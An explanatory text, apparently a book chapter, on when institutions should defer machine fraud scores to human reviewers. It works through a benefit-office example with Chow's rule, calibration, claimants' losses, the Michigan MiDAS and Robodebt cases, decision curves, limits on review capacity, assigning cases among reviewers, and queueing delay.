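The benefit office faces a version of this problem when its reviewer clears a highly suspicious claim. On the example's figures, the office should stop the claim anyway, but those figures are based on the same error rate for every clearance. A reviewer who has phoned an employer and confirmed the claimant's wages knows something that isn't in the machine's data, and overruling them because of their average error rate would be the mistake that Milli and colleagues simulated. It would be safer to ask reviewers for their reasons, or at least to check how often clearances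 of high-scoring claims turned out to be right.

### If the probabilities are wrong

All these rules take the probability as given. If the machine gives a group of claims a score of 1 percent but 3 percent of them are fraudulent, the office pays them all at an expected cost of 60 euros each, when deferring would have cost 39. If it scores another group at 20 percent but only 8 percent are fraudulent, the office stops them all at an expected cost of 92 euros each, when deferring would have cost 69. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly conclude that their robot will be hard for people to correct if it is overconfident in its estimates, and ineffective if it is underconfident.

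*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that Chow's rule depends only on which side of each threshold the probability is on. The office would stop a claim at either 40 or 70 percent, so scoring a claim at 40 percent when its true probability is 70 percent doesn't change the decision. The office therefore needs its scores to be accurate near 1.5 and 11.3 percent, and can tolerate large errors elsewhere.

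However, an estimated probability near 1.5 percent is hard to verify. Among 1,000 claims with that true probability, the office would expect 15 frauds, but chance alone could easily produce 11 or 19. Yu and colleagues estimated how often their machine erred from 1,195 days of data, and say that a longer record is needed to determine risks of around 1 percent.

The training data can also distort the probabilities. Horvitz's team first trained LookOut on about 500 messages that required the calendar and 500 that did not. If far fewer than half of a user's messages concern meetings, a classifier trained on that mixture will give probabilities that are too high unless someone corrects them, and the program will interrupt too often.

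Fumera and colleagues showed that when the probabilities are wrong, Chow's single threshold may no longer give the best trade-off between errors and rejections. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, which can be stricter where the machine is overconfident and looser where it is underconfident. On images of farmland with five classes, such as potatoes and bare soil, their rule was more accurate than Chow's at every rejection rate they tried, up to 20 percent. But they chose the thresholds on the same pixels they used for the comparison, and a rule with five adjustable thresholds will nearly always fit the same data better than a rule with one. Some of the gain might disappear on new images.

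Miscalibration can raise the cost of using Chow's rule. In the river study, that cost was equivalent to 0.42 reviews a day with Yu and colleagues' main classifier and 1.48 with one they had deliberately made overconfident. When they recalibrated 12 ordinary classifiers, the cost fell for only six. Methods that train the deferral rule itself from data are designed to avoid relying on the machine's raw confidence.

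### Why low confidence is not enough

At the benefit office, the claims that most need a review are those with a fraud probability near 4.8 percent, even though the machine is about 95 percent certain, by a simple confidence measure, that they are valid. Many systems instead defer the cases on which the machine is least confident, which for two classes means those with a probability near 50 percent. That would be a mistake here, because stopping a 50 percent claim has a much lower expected cost than paying it, and the example's reviewer would release too many frauds to be worth consulting.

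Confidence rules also often leave out one of the three options. If the machine calls a claim fraudulent only above 50 percent, it treats a claim with a 30 percent chance of fraud as valid. The rule then compares only paying the claim, which costs 600 euros, with deferring it, which costs 201. It therefore favours deferring, although stopping the claim would cost only 70 euros.

The same thing happened on the Columbia River. When the machine predicted a warm day only above 50 percent, its errors cost the equivalent of about 2.6 reviews a day, according to Yu and colleagues' figures. Lowering the cutoff to reflect the costs reduced this to 0.6 without any reviewer. Adding a perfect reviewer under Chow's rule reduced it to 0.42. An institution that measured the benefit of human review against the machine with the 50 percent cutoff would credit reviewers with a reduction that came mostly from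 changing the cutoff.

A low confidence score also doesn't indicate whether the reviewer would do better. Yu and colleagues show that deferring a group of cases raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine on that group. Their cost-based rule deferred 44 percent of days, and the machine was right on 93 percent of those days, about the same as on all days. Deferring them to a simulated reviewer who was right 90 percent of the time therefore reduced overall accuracy from 92.7 to 91.3 percent, while deferring them to one who was right 95 percent of the time increased it to 93.6 percent. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so a review that lowers it can still save money if it prevents enough of the expensive errors.

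Finally, a machine can be confident and wrong. Yu and colleagues applied the classifier they had trained on the Columbia River to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on between 34 and 83 percent of days. Chow's rule deferred only 8 to 36 percent of days at these stations, because the classifier's confidence was high for most of its mistakes. At eight of the ten, having a perfect reviewer check every day's classification had the lowest cost of the policies they compared.

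## Whose losses are counted

The arrangements identified as cheapest so far are those that cost the benefit office least. In the example, an honest claimant whose payment stops loses 1,500 euros, but the calculations barely include that loss. A modeller has to choose between at least three totals. The institution's loss function counts only what the institution loses, and the decision subject's counts only what the claimant or patient loses. A social loss function adds up the losses of everyone affected.

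Calculating a social total first requires a moral choice. When the office pays a fraudulent claim of 2,000 euros, the fraudster gains what the office loses. An economist who counted every gain and loss would cancel the two and keep only the indirect harm, such as weaker deterrence. Most people would refuse to count the fraudster's gain, and the totals below leave it out.

### Adding the claimants' losses

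With the claimant's 1,500 euros added to the office's 100, each wrongful stop costs 1,600 euros.

| Arrangement | Office's loss (euros) | Claimants' loss (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 109,400 | 441,000 | 550,400 |
| Reviewer alone | 329,800 | 147,000 | 476,800 |
| Reviewer checks flagged claims | 185,400 | 4,400 | 189,800 |
| Either can flag | 253,800 | 583,600 | 837,400 |
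| Pay every claim unchecked | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |

The machine alone was the cheapest arrangement for the office, but it now costs more than the reviewer alone and nearly three times as much as having the reviewer check flagged claims. It even costs more than paying every claim without looking for fraud.

The result does not depend on the figure being exactly 1,500. Checking flagged claims has a lower total than the machine alone once a wrongful stop costs the claimant more than about 261 euros. The same is true of paying everyone above about 990 euros, and of reading every claim above about 1,120.

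Much of the machine's high total cost comes from its threshold. Paying and stopping a claim now have equal expected costs at a fraud probability of 44 percent, instead of 4.8 percent. If the scores follow the two bell curves assumed earlier, moving the machine's threshold to 44 percent would cut its total from 550,400 to about 251,000 euros without any reviewer.

The deferral band, which was 1.5 to 11.3 percent, becomes roughly 2.5 to 71.6 percent, so the average flagged claim, at 35 percent, now falls well inside it.

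On the same bell curves, the reviewer reads about 820 claims a month instead of 860, but 111 of these are fraudulent instead of 35, because the office now defers many claims that it used to stop unread. The new band saves claimants about 297,000 euros a month but costs the office about 38,000 more than the old one, so a manager who answers only for the office's budget would see the change as a loss.

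### How an institution's losses diverge from its subjects'

The institution and the decision subject also notice different errors. A wrongly stopped claimant knows about the mistake at once, but the office records a prevented fraud. If one in ten of the 294 wrongly stopped claimants appeals and wins, the office learns of 29 mistakes among 454 flagged claims. It might then estimate that 6 percent of its flags are wrong, when the true figure is 65 percent.

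Appeals also shift a burden onto the claimant, who has to find documents, take time off work and wait. If the office's 100 euros is mostly the expense of handling appeals, a form so confusing that half the appellants give up would reduce that cost to about 50 euros. With no reviewer, the office's cheapest threshold for stopping a claim would then fall from 4.8 to 2.4 percent. An office that used the lower threshold would wrongly stop more claims, even though the form had made those mistakes harder to correct.

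The figure of 1,500 euros is an average, too. A claimant with savings might lose 300 euros from a wrongful stop, while one who misses the rent might lose 5,000. Under the earlier formula, the office should stop the first claim unread if the probability of fraud is above 38 percent, but the second only if it is above 89 percent. Using separate limits would reduce the total loss, but the office would have to ask claimants about their savings and treat two people differently on identical evidence. It could avoid the problem by making the error less harmful for everyone, for instance by continuing payments until it has heard an appeal.

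### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find fraud among people who had received unemployment benefits. State law defined fraud as an overpayment caused by an intentional and material misrepresentation. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how the system reached its findings.

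MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly figures, the system spread the quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone who earned 6,500 dollars in five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned 500 dollars every week, including the eight spent on benefits.

The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. Because MiDAS searched six years of claims, it could send the form to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. It did the same when a claimant chose "I needed the money" as the reason, even if they denied giving false information.

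A claimant found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty, with interest of 1 percent a month. The penalty was four times the overpayment, or twice the overpayment for a first finding of less than 500 dollars. After 30 days without an appeal, the system demanded payment, and the state could then take the money from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, received a demand for 7,095 dollars in benefits plus a penalty of 28,380 dollars. She said she had not known about the questionnaire, although the court noted that someone had opened her account 22 times in the year after it arrived.

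Staff took part in some of these findings. An examiner opened Cahoo's case, and employees could issue findings themselves, but they followed the same if-then rules as the software. Staff had been reluctant to find fraud because they saw such findings as "too punitive on the claimant", and a contractor had recommended automation to overcome this reluctance. The staff had been giving weight to the claimant's loss, which the contractor treated as a fault to correct.

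#### How often the findings were wrong

The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings in the 40,195 cases the computer had resolved, and 44 percent in the other 22,589, which investigators had handled after the computer referred them. Gielczyk's *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (2019) reports that an earlier review of more than 22,000 of the computer's findings found a 93 percent error rate.

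The gap between 85 and 44 percent doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the computer may have referred them different kinds of cases. It is also unclear how much of the process ran without people. The agency once estimated that what the plaintiffs called auto-adjudication might account for only about 14.8 percent of all the findings. But its review attributed 64 percent of the unappealed cases to the computer, presumably using a broader definition.

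These percentages are shares of fraud findings, and a high share of false alarms is normal when fraud is rare. False alarms do limited harm if someone investigates before acting, but Michigan attached penalties to them. If a wrongly accused claimant has to repay $1,000 and pay a $4,000 penalty, and a missed fraud costs the state $1,000, a finding of fraud has the lower expected social cost only when the probability of fraud is above 83 percent, whereas about 15 percent of the computer's findings were upheld on review.

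The count of errors also depends on whether it covers wrong demands for repayment or wrong fraud penalties. The Talent Investment Agency stated that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. By that account, the agency was right to demand repayment from them but wrong to penalize them. Partway through the review, however, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) had reported that 72 percent of reversals so far involved wages averaged over a quarter, a method that can show an overpayment where there was none.

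Appeals would have revealed few of these mistakes. They resolved only 4,955 cases from the period, while the review reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. In FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), an advocate describes people who did appeal taking time off work to attend hearings in person, only to have their cases dismissed when they arrived. The backlog of appeals, which had begun growing before MiDAS started, peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

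#### Who paid for the errors

A wrongful fraud finding that nobody overturned brought the state money. Gielczyk reports that the balance of the account for penalties and interest rose from 3.1 million dollars in 2011 to 160.1 million in 2018. Some of the growth came before MiDAS, some of the money came from employers, and nobody knows how much came from wrongly accused claimants. But a false positive could have a negative cost to the state's budget. Under a model that minimised losses to that budget, the best policy would be to find fraud wherever the state could collect.

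Lawsuits later shifted part of the cost back to the state. The agency's review followed one of them, and the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Another suit began with Grant Bauserman, who had been told to pay $19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), he protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway and only later declared its findings void and returned the money. The court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for such violations of due process. It took the plaintiffs' allegations as true because it was deciding whether the case could go ahead.

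The state settled for 20 million dollars, and a court gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people share the money (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). Michigan Public (2022) reported that many others would get nothing, because the settlement covered only people whose money the state had first taken after a certain date. In Cahoo's case, a federal appeals court held in 2023 that the agency's supervisors were not liable, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law (summarised in Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023). An official who designed the system in 2013 and considered only likely legal costs would therefore have counted a fraction of the harm, and the state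 did not have to pay most of that fraction until years later.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar averaging error without accusing people of fraud. From 2015 the government spread annual income from tax records evenly over fortnights and told welfare recipients they owed money unless they could show otherwise. Much of the burden was the work of disproving a debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old, whereas Michigan's penalties multiplied the cost of each mistake. In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

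### Where cost ratios come from

To choose a threshold, an institution needs to know how bad a missed fraud is compared with a wrongful stop. It can ask people, but few can answer a direct question about ratios, so it helps to have them choose between two outcomes. At the office, the machine alone pays 40 fraudulent claims and stops 294 valid ones, while adding a check on flagged claims means 88 fraudulent claims are paid and 3 valid ones are stopped. Leaving aside the cost of reviews, someone who prefers the second outcome considers one missed fraud less bad than about six wrongful stops. Asking about more pairs of outcomes would narrow the range.

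An auditor and a claimant would probably give different cost ratios, and averaging them would hide the disagreement. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues (2019) instead worked with a charity that distributes donated food. They asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to compare possible deliveries, built a model of each participant's preferences, and had the models vote on where each donation should go. A benefit office could do the same with claimants, although honest claimants would have to trust that their answers would affect the threshold.

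A threshold for stopping claims also implies a ratio, just as the review thresholds did. If an institution stops claims above a fraud probability of t, and nobody reviews them, the ratio is:

L₁ / L₂ = (1 − t) / t

Based on the bell curves, the office's original machine stops claims with more than about a 7.7 percent chance of fraud. That threshold makes sense if a missed fraud is 12 times as bad as a wrongful stop. But if the claimant's loss is included, a missed fraud is only 1.25 times as bad, using the example's figures.

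In medicine, researchers often measure the harm from missed diagnoses and false alarms in quality-adjusted life years. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in worse health counts as less. To set that value, an interviewer might ask how many healthy years a person would consider as good as ten years with a condition. If the answer is eight, each year with the condition counts as 0.8. A missed cancer might then mean a loss of several quality-adjusted years, and a false alarm a small fraction of one. Combining these losses with the cost of a doctor's time requires a price per year, as in cost-effectiveness studies of mammography.

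### Decision curves

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, compares tests and prediction models over a range of cost ratios. Its measure is net benefit:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the probability at which the decision-maker is indifferent between acting and not acting. The fraction t / (1 − t) is the loss from a false positive relative to the loss from a false negative. Net benefit is the share of cases correctly caught, minus the share that are false positives multiplied by this fraction. Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero.

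Per 10,000 claims, the machine catches 160 frauds and wrongly stops 294 claims. At the office's threshold of 4.8 percent, one wrongful stop counts for a twentieth of a missed fraud, so the machine's net benefit is 160 − 14.7, or about 145. This is equivalent to catching 145 frauds with no wrongful stops. At the social threshold of 44 percent, a wrongful stop counts for 0.8 of a missed fraud and the net benefit is 160 − 235, or −75, so paying everyone has a lower total cost than using the machine alone.

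Plotting net benefit against t shows where the best arrangement changes. After subtracting the cost of reviews, the machine alone does better than the check on flagged claims when t is below about 15 percent, and worse when it is above. People who disagree about whether t should be 30 or 60 percent can therefore still agree on the check. (The machine's verdicts stay fixed here. With a model that gives probabilities, the analyst recalculates the flags for each value of t.)

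### Are the ratios arbitrary?

A sceptic could object that such numbers only look precise. Nobody observed the claimant's loss of 1,500 euros, and another analyst could have chosen 500 or 5,000 and made a different recommendation.

The usual reply is that an institution applies a ratio even if it refuses to state one. Whatever threshold it chooses, it accepts some number of wrongful stops for each fraud caught, and if it leaves its software at the default of 50 percent, it is acting as if a wrongful stop and a missed fraud were equally bad. Writing the ratio down lets other people challenge it. Michigan's rule that an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud also implied a ratio, but nobody had to defend it.

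The ratio of error costs implied by a threshold is a good way to expose a policy's consequences, but it can't show that anyone endorsed them. A manager might choose a threshold based on how many cases staff have time to read, without judging the errors at all. The formula also gives the right ratio only if the scores are calibrated. And some requirements are not thresholds on a probability. A right to a hearing, for example, applies however likely the fraud is, and not everyone accepts that such a right can be traded off against other losses.

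An arbitrary figure also matters less when the recommendation stays the same across a wide range of figures. Someone who doubts the 1,500 euros only has to decide whether wrongly losing benefits costs a claimant more than 261 euros.

### Objections to predicting at all

*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023), raises a more basic objection to using machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, and then making decisions about them based on those predictions. Supporters usually justify this practice as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that seven recurring flaws undermine those claims, so developers should have to show that a particular use is legitimate.

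Several of the flaws affect the quantities in an expected-cost model. The outcome in the data may be a poor stand-in for the one that matters, or the people in the training data may differ from those the system will judge. Social outcomes may be too hard to predict well. Even a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because the decision can change what happens. The remaining flaws are unequal performance across groups, people changing their behaviour to suit the system, and the difficulty of contesting its decisions.

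MiDAS followed fixed rules and looked for past fraud, so it falls outside this definition, but it had at least two of the same flaws. It could not determine intent, and its notices made the findings hard to contest.

Defenders of prediction can answer that if an agency abandons its model, officials or fixed rules will usually make those decisions instead, and they make mistakes too. Reviewers reversed 44 percent of the Michigan findings that investigators had handled. But defenders who answer this way assume that someone has to make the decision. In the example, paying every claim cost less than using either the machine alone or the reviewer alone, and a comparison between machines and people would have left that option out.

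A second answer is that most of the flaws come in degrees, and an institution can check for them. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) offers questions for this purpose, based on the social sciences' theory of validity, which concerns whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. The institution can also account for poor contestability in the model by assigning a higher cost to each false positive. But it must first fix any mismatch between the data and the real question. If p is the probability that wages and benefits overlap in a quarter, not the probability of fraud, multiplying it by the cost of missing a fraud gives a meaningless number, however carefully the office has worked out that cost.

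## The cost and scarcity of human review

So far the benefit office has bought as many reviews as it wanted at 20 euros each, which few institutions can do. The cost of a review can mean a fee, a limit on reviewers' time, or the other work reviewers give up, and each meaning leads to a different number of reviews.

The office pays a fee for each extra review, for instance to an outside contractor. If the fee is 20 euros, the office should send a claim to a human reviewer whenever the review prevents more than 20 euros of expected loss. About 860 claims a month met this condition.

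Salaried reviewers cost the same whether they read 100 claims or 400, so an extra review costs nothing while they have time to spare. If their spare time were unlimited, the office would defer every claim on which a reviewer would prevent any loss, or about 4,300 of the 10,000. Once the reviewers' hours are full, reading one more claim means leaving another unread, so the cost of a review is the loss that reviewing the other claim would have prevented.

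Reviewers usually have other duties. Suppose each hour they spend on appeals prevents 200 euros of loss. A 15-minute review then costs 50 euros regardless of the reviewer's wage, and the office should defer only about 240 claims.

Software companies face this problem because programmers check each other's changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company. Its technology chief wanted AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, but the number of changes each reviewer handled also doubled. Automated checks soon covered more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

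The company measured its target in completed changes, which left out the extra load on reviewers. Yet the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. The automated checks may have been an adequate substitute, the lost human reviews may have been preventing little damage, or the damage may take longer to appear. He et al. studied a single company and could not determine which explanation was right.

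### The price implied by a limit

Suppose the office's reviewer has time for 400 claims a month, all claims take equally long to read, and each review still costs 20 euros. To choose the 400, the office can calculate how much expected loss a review of each claim would prevent:

loss prevented = min[p × L₁, (1 − p) × L₂] − [p × mᵣ × L₁ + (1 − p) × fᵣ × L₂]

The first bracket is the lower of the expected costs of paying the claim unread and stopping it unread. The second is the expected cost of the reviewer's errors. The office sorts the claims by the result and works down the list until the reviewer's time runs out.

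Under the bell curves assumed earlier, reviewing the 400th claim prevents about 40 euros of loss. Economists call this amount the shadow price of the limit. A claim on which a review would prevent 30 euros of loss should go unreviewed, even though the fee is only 20 euros, because the reviewer can prevent more loss by spending the time on other claims. Replacing c with 40 euros in the formulas for the deferral band gives the band's new limits.

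| Reviews available per month | Implied price of a review (euros) | Fraud probabilities reviewed | Office's total cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 105,000 |
| 200 | 53 | 3.8–6.6% | 97,000 |
| 400 | 40 | 2.9–8.5% | 92,000 |
| 600 | 29 | 2.2–10.0% | 89,000 |
| 860 | 20 | 1.5–11.3% | 88,000 |

The first 200 reviews save the office about 8,000 euros, and the last 260 save about 1,000. Yu and colleagues proved that if an institution always reviews the cases with the largest expected savings first, each additional review saves no more than the one before.

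The office can also use the implied price to decide whether to hire more reviewers. At 400 reviews a month, one more review would prevent nearly 40 euros of loss for a fee of 20 euros. If the office also counted claimants' losses, the implied price at that capacity would be about 84 euros. An office that considers only its own budget will therefore underestimate the cost of having too few reviewers.

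When some claims take longer to review than others, the office should rank them by the loss that review prevents per minute. Suppose reviewing one claim takes 30 minutes and prevents 60 euros of loss, or 2 euros a minute, while reviewing another takes 10 minutes and prevents 40 euros, or 4 euros a minute. An hour spent on claims like the second prevents 240 euros of loss, compared with 120 for claims like the first.

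Claims arrive throughout the month, so the office can't sort them all in advance. It can estimate the implied price from past months and defer a claim to a reviewer when that would prevent more loss than the price. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, adjust the price as cases come in. If a reviewer should get 4 percent of cases, a running tally rises by 0.96 when they receive a case and falls by 0.04 when they don't, but never drops below zero. The method subtracts a multiple of this tally from the reviewer's expected accuracy when assigning each case, so a reviewer who has had too many is less likely to get the next one.

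Wu and colleagues treat each person's share of the cases as a target that the system must meet. The office's limit is instead a maximum, so the reviewer should be able to stop early when reviewing the remaining claims isn't worth the fee. A full queue also keeps cases waiting, which is one reason *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of a deferral depend on the state of the queue.

### Why the riskiest cases may not need a reviewer

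Institutions short of reviewers often give them the riskiest cases first. If the office did this, it would review the 400 claims with the highest probability of fraud, all above about 9 percent. Its total cost would be about 182,000 euros, compared with 92,000 for the best choice of 400 claims and 105,000 for no reviews.

The machine would have stopped all 400 claims. About 155 of them are fraudulent, and the reviewer releases 47 of those. These mistakes cost the office far more than it saves when the reviewer releases valid claims.

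Risk can also mean the probability that the machine's output is wrong. Ranking cases by that probability is more sensible, but it still ignores whether a reviewer could put the mistake right. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose this score for checking a language model's answers:

review value = risk × repairability × severity / cost of review

The test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers contained a deliberately introduced error, such as a wrong number or an overstated scope. With capacity to review 20 percent of the answers, ranking by risk left 60.5 percent of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0 percent. The two rankings nearly tied because, with 144 reviews and 360 wrong answers, any ranking would leave at least 60 percent of the wrong answers unreviewed.

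The rankings differed in which wrong answers they selected. Ranking by risk picked about 43 errors that could be corrected from the available evidence, while ranking by review value picked about 102. After those corrections, 88.1 percent of the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 71.6 percent under the review-value ranking.

That gain came from reviewing less serious errors in place of more serious ones. Park and colleagues rated a mistaken conclusion as three times as severe as a wrong number but only a fifth as repairable, so at equal risk the wrong number had the higher review value. When they weighted the remaining errors by severity, ranking by review value did worse than ranking by risk. It also left every overstated scope unreviewed.

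The test also favours review value. Park and colleagues set the repairability scores by hand for each type of error, and their rules for counting an error as corrected depended largely on those types. When they raised all the scores by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. No human reviewers took part, and the measure did not count withholding a bad answer that nobody could correct as a benefit, although that might be a reviewer's most useful action. The experiment therefore shows that the two rankings can select very different cases, but not how much an institution would gain by switching.

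Park and colleagues note that when cases take different amounts of time to review, choosing the best set is a knapsack problem, and ranking by value per minute gives only an approximate answer. With 30 minutes left, for example, the ranking would put a 20-minute case worth 100 euros ahead of a 30-minute case worth 120, leaving the last ten minutes unused. The loss is small if cases are short compared with the working day.

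### Spending the time that automation frees

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* had already treated human effort as a budget to allocate in 2019. A planner chooses which cases to leave to the algorithm and how much effort to spend on each of the others, so as to minimise total errors without exceeding the budget. The planner ranks cases by a triage score:

triage score = expected human error − expected algorithm error

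The algorithm decides the cases with the highest scores. The expected human error depends on how much effort each remaining case gets, so automating some cases can make people more accurate on the others. If 1,000 images need a diagnosis and doctors can provide 1,000 readings, automating two thirds of the images leaves enough readings for three doctors to review each remaining image and decide by majority vote.

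The paper tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors check for damage caused by diabetes. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5 percent of the time and the algorithm about 4 percent. Using triage scores to divide the images between the algorithm and doctors, and using the doctor readings this saved for extra readings of the doctors' images, reduced the error rate to about 3.5 percent. An institution that compared only average error rates would have automated everything and missed that improvement.

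Doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on about 5 percent of the images. The triage score also identified a group, making up 44 percent of the images, on which the algorithm made no mistakes, so reviewing those images would have wasted doctors' time. This group was smaller in a second set of images with noisier diagnoses.

Better predictions of who would err could have increased the gain. Ranking the images by actual error rates, which no hospital would know in advance, gave much better results than ranking them by predicted rates. The researchers suggest that improving these predictions may now be worth more than further small improvements in the algorithm's diagnoses.

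### When reviews paid for themselves on the Columbia River

The value of a review depends heavily on the cost of the error it might prevent. Yu and colleagues varied the cost of a missed warm day on the Columbia River while fixing the cost of a false alarm at three times that of a review. They used their own deferral rule, which estimates the machine's chance of error from several signals, including its confidence and how unusual the day's data are.

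When a missed warm day cost as much as 5 reviews, deferral cost slightly more than using the machine alone, at the equivalent of 0.275 reviews a day compared with 0.268. Deferral was 19.2 percent cheaper than the machine alone when a miss cost as much as 10 reviews, and 78.4 percent cheaper when it cost as much as 100.

The last figure matches a comparison with the machine at its 50 percent cutoff, so most of the saving comes from adjusting the cutoff. At the adjusted cutoff, the machine's errors cost 0.596 a day. Yu and colleagues' rule with a perfect reviewer cost 0.567 a day, about 5 percent less.

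Chow's simpler rule cost only 0.416 a day. It deferred 31 percent of days, compared with 44 percent under Yu and colleagues' rule. Even with fewer reviews, errors cost less under Chow's rule, at 0.106 a day compared with 0.127 after subtracting review costs. Yu and colleagues' rule was slightly better at ranking days by the machine's chance of error, but there was too little data for it to accurately estimate the risks near 1 percent that matter at these costs.

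The results were much worse with a reviewer who was right only 70 percent of the time. The cost was 1.994 a day under a rule that assumed the reviewer was always right. A rule that accounted for the reviewer's accuracy reduced the cost to 1.563 and the share of days deferred from 44 to 36.8 percent. But only 84.2 percent of the final decisions were correct, compared with 92.7 percent for the machine alone, and the cost was still more than twice that of the machine with an adjusted cutoff. The reviewer was simulated and made errors at random, whereas a real one might do better on easy days and worse on hard ones.

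Yu and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which days to review when the number of reviews was fixed. Chow's rule had the lowest cost when reviewers had to check 15 or 20 percent of days, but other methods did better at lower and higher rates. An institution should therefore compare methods at its own review capacity. It should also treat that capacity as a maximum rather than a quota, because some reviews may cost more than they save.

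### Reviewers with different skills

Sending every deferred case to the best reviewer would quickly fill that person's day. Suppose the office has an experienced reviewer and a new one, each with time for one more claim. The figures show how much expected loss each reviewer would prevent.

| Claim | Experienced reviewer (euros) | New reviewer (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 65 |
| B | 60 | 20 |

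The experienced reviewer is better on both claims and prevents the most loss on claim A. But if they take A, the new reviewer is left with B, and together they prevent 90 euros of loss. If they swap claims, they prevent 125 euros.

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, argue that an analyst who is better than everyone else should get the hardest cases, where colleagues are most likely to err. Wu and colleagues proved a more precise result, that the best person should get the cases on which their advantage is largest. For example, a claim may be so obscure that an experienced reviewer and a less experienced one would both be guessing. The case is hard, but giving it to the experienced reviewer would waste their time.

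Wu and colleagues also proved that the best assignment can always be produced by charging the right price for each person's time. In the example, any charge between 5 and 40 euros for the experienced reviewer makes the new reviewer the better choice for claim A and the experienced reviewer the better choice for claim B.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system that makes such assignments for whole batches of cases, such as a day's work. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another predicts how likely each analyst is to decide a case correctly. A solver then searches for the best assignment that keeps to each analyst's quota. Managers can change the quotas daily, for instance when someone is ill, without retraining the models.

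They tested it on artificial bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts. On average, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent. In one of the two scenarios with their main cost ratio, errors cost 3.40 units per 100 cases. The cost was 3.63 when another method gave each case to the analyst who seemed best among those with room, 4.0 with random assignment, and 4.58 when the machine decided everything. The difference between 3.40 and 3.63 doesn't isolate the benefit of planning the whole batch, because the two methods also modeled the analysts differently.

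Careful allocation can't help if the institution doesn't know what its reviewers are good at. In one of the six scenarios, the model that predicted when analysts would be right did worse than chance, and the system did no better than random assignment. A missed fraud in that scenario cost nearly 90 times as much as a false alarm.

Learning how well each analyst handles different kinds of cases also uses up review capacity. Leitão and colleagues point out that a team of nine analysts could handle only a ninth as many deferred cases if all nine reviewed each one. Alves and colleagues built a system that needs only one analyst's decision per case, but its training data came from cases assigned at random. An institution that always gives each analyst the same kinds of cases learns little about how that analyst would do on others.

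If the best analyst is assigned all the hardest cases, they will make more mistakes than a colleague with easy ones, and managers who compare error rates may wrongly conclude that they are less capable. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would make appraisals fairer and provide data for updating the models. The office would lose a little on each of these reviews, because the analyst could have read a more valuable claim instead.

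## What delay costs and what it buys

A limit on reviews caps the number of claims the office's reviewers can read in a month, but it doesn't set how long each claim waits. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on a claim that has sat in a queue for three days, the review cost covers only the 15 minutes. The delay cost depends on the three days and on what happens to the claimant during them.

The harm from delay depends largely on what the office does while the claim waits. If it keeps paying, a valid claimant loses nothing and a fraudulent one gets a few more days of payments. If it holds the payment, a valid claimant may miss a rent payment.

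### Queues near capacity

Suppose the office's reviewers work as one team that can clear an average of 500 claims a month. Claims reach them at random times, and some take longer to read than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from deferral to decision, in months, is:

1 / (claims the team can clear per month − claims deferred per month)

| Claims deferred per month | Share of time the team is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of claims waiting or being read |
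|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80% | 0.3 days | 4 |
| 454 | 91% | 0.65 days | 10 |
| 490 | 98% | 3 days | 49 |
| 498 | 99.6% | 15 days | 249 |

The review takes 0.06 days in every row, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. The last column follows from Little's law in queueing theory, by which the average number of cases in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time they stay.

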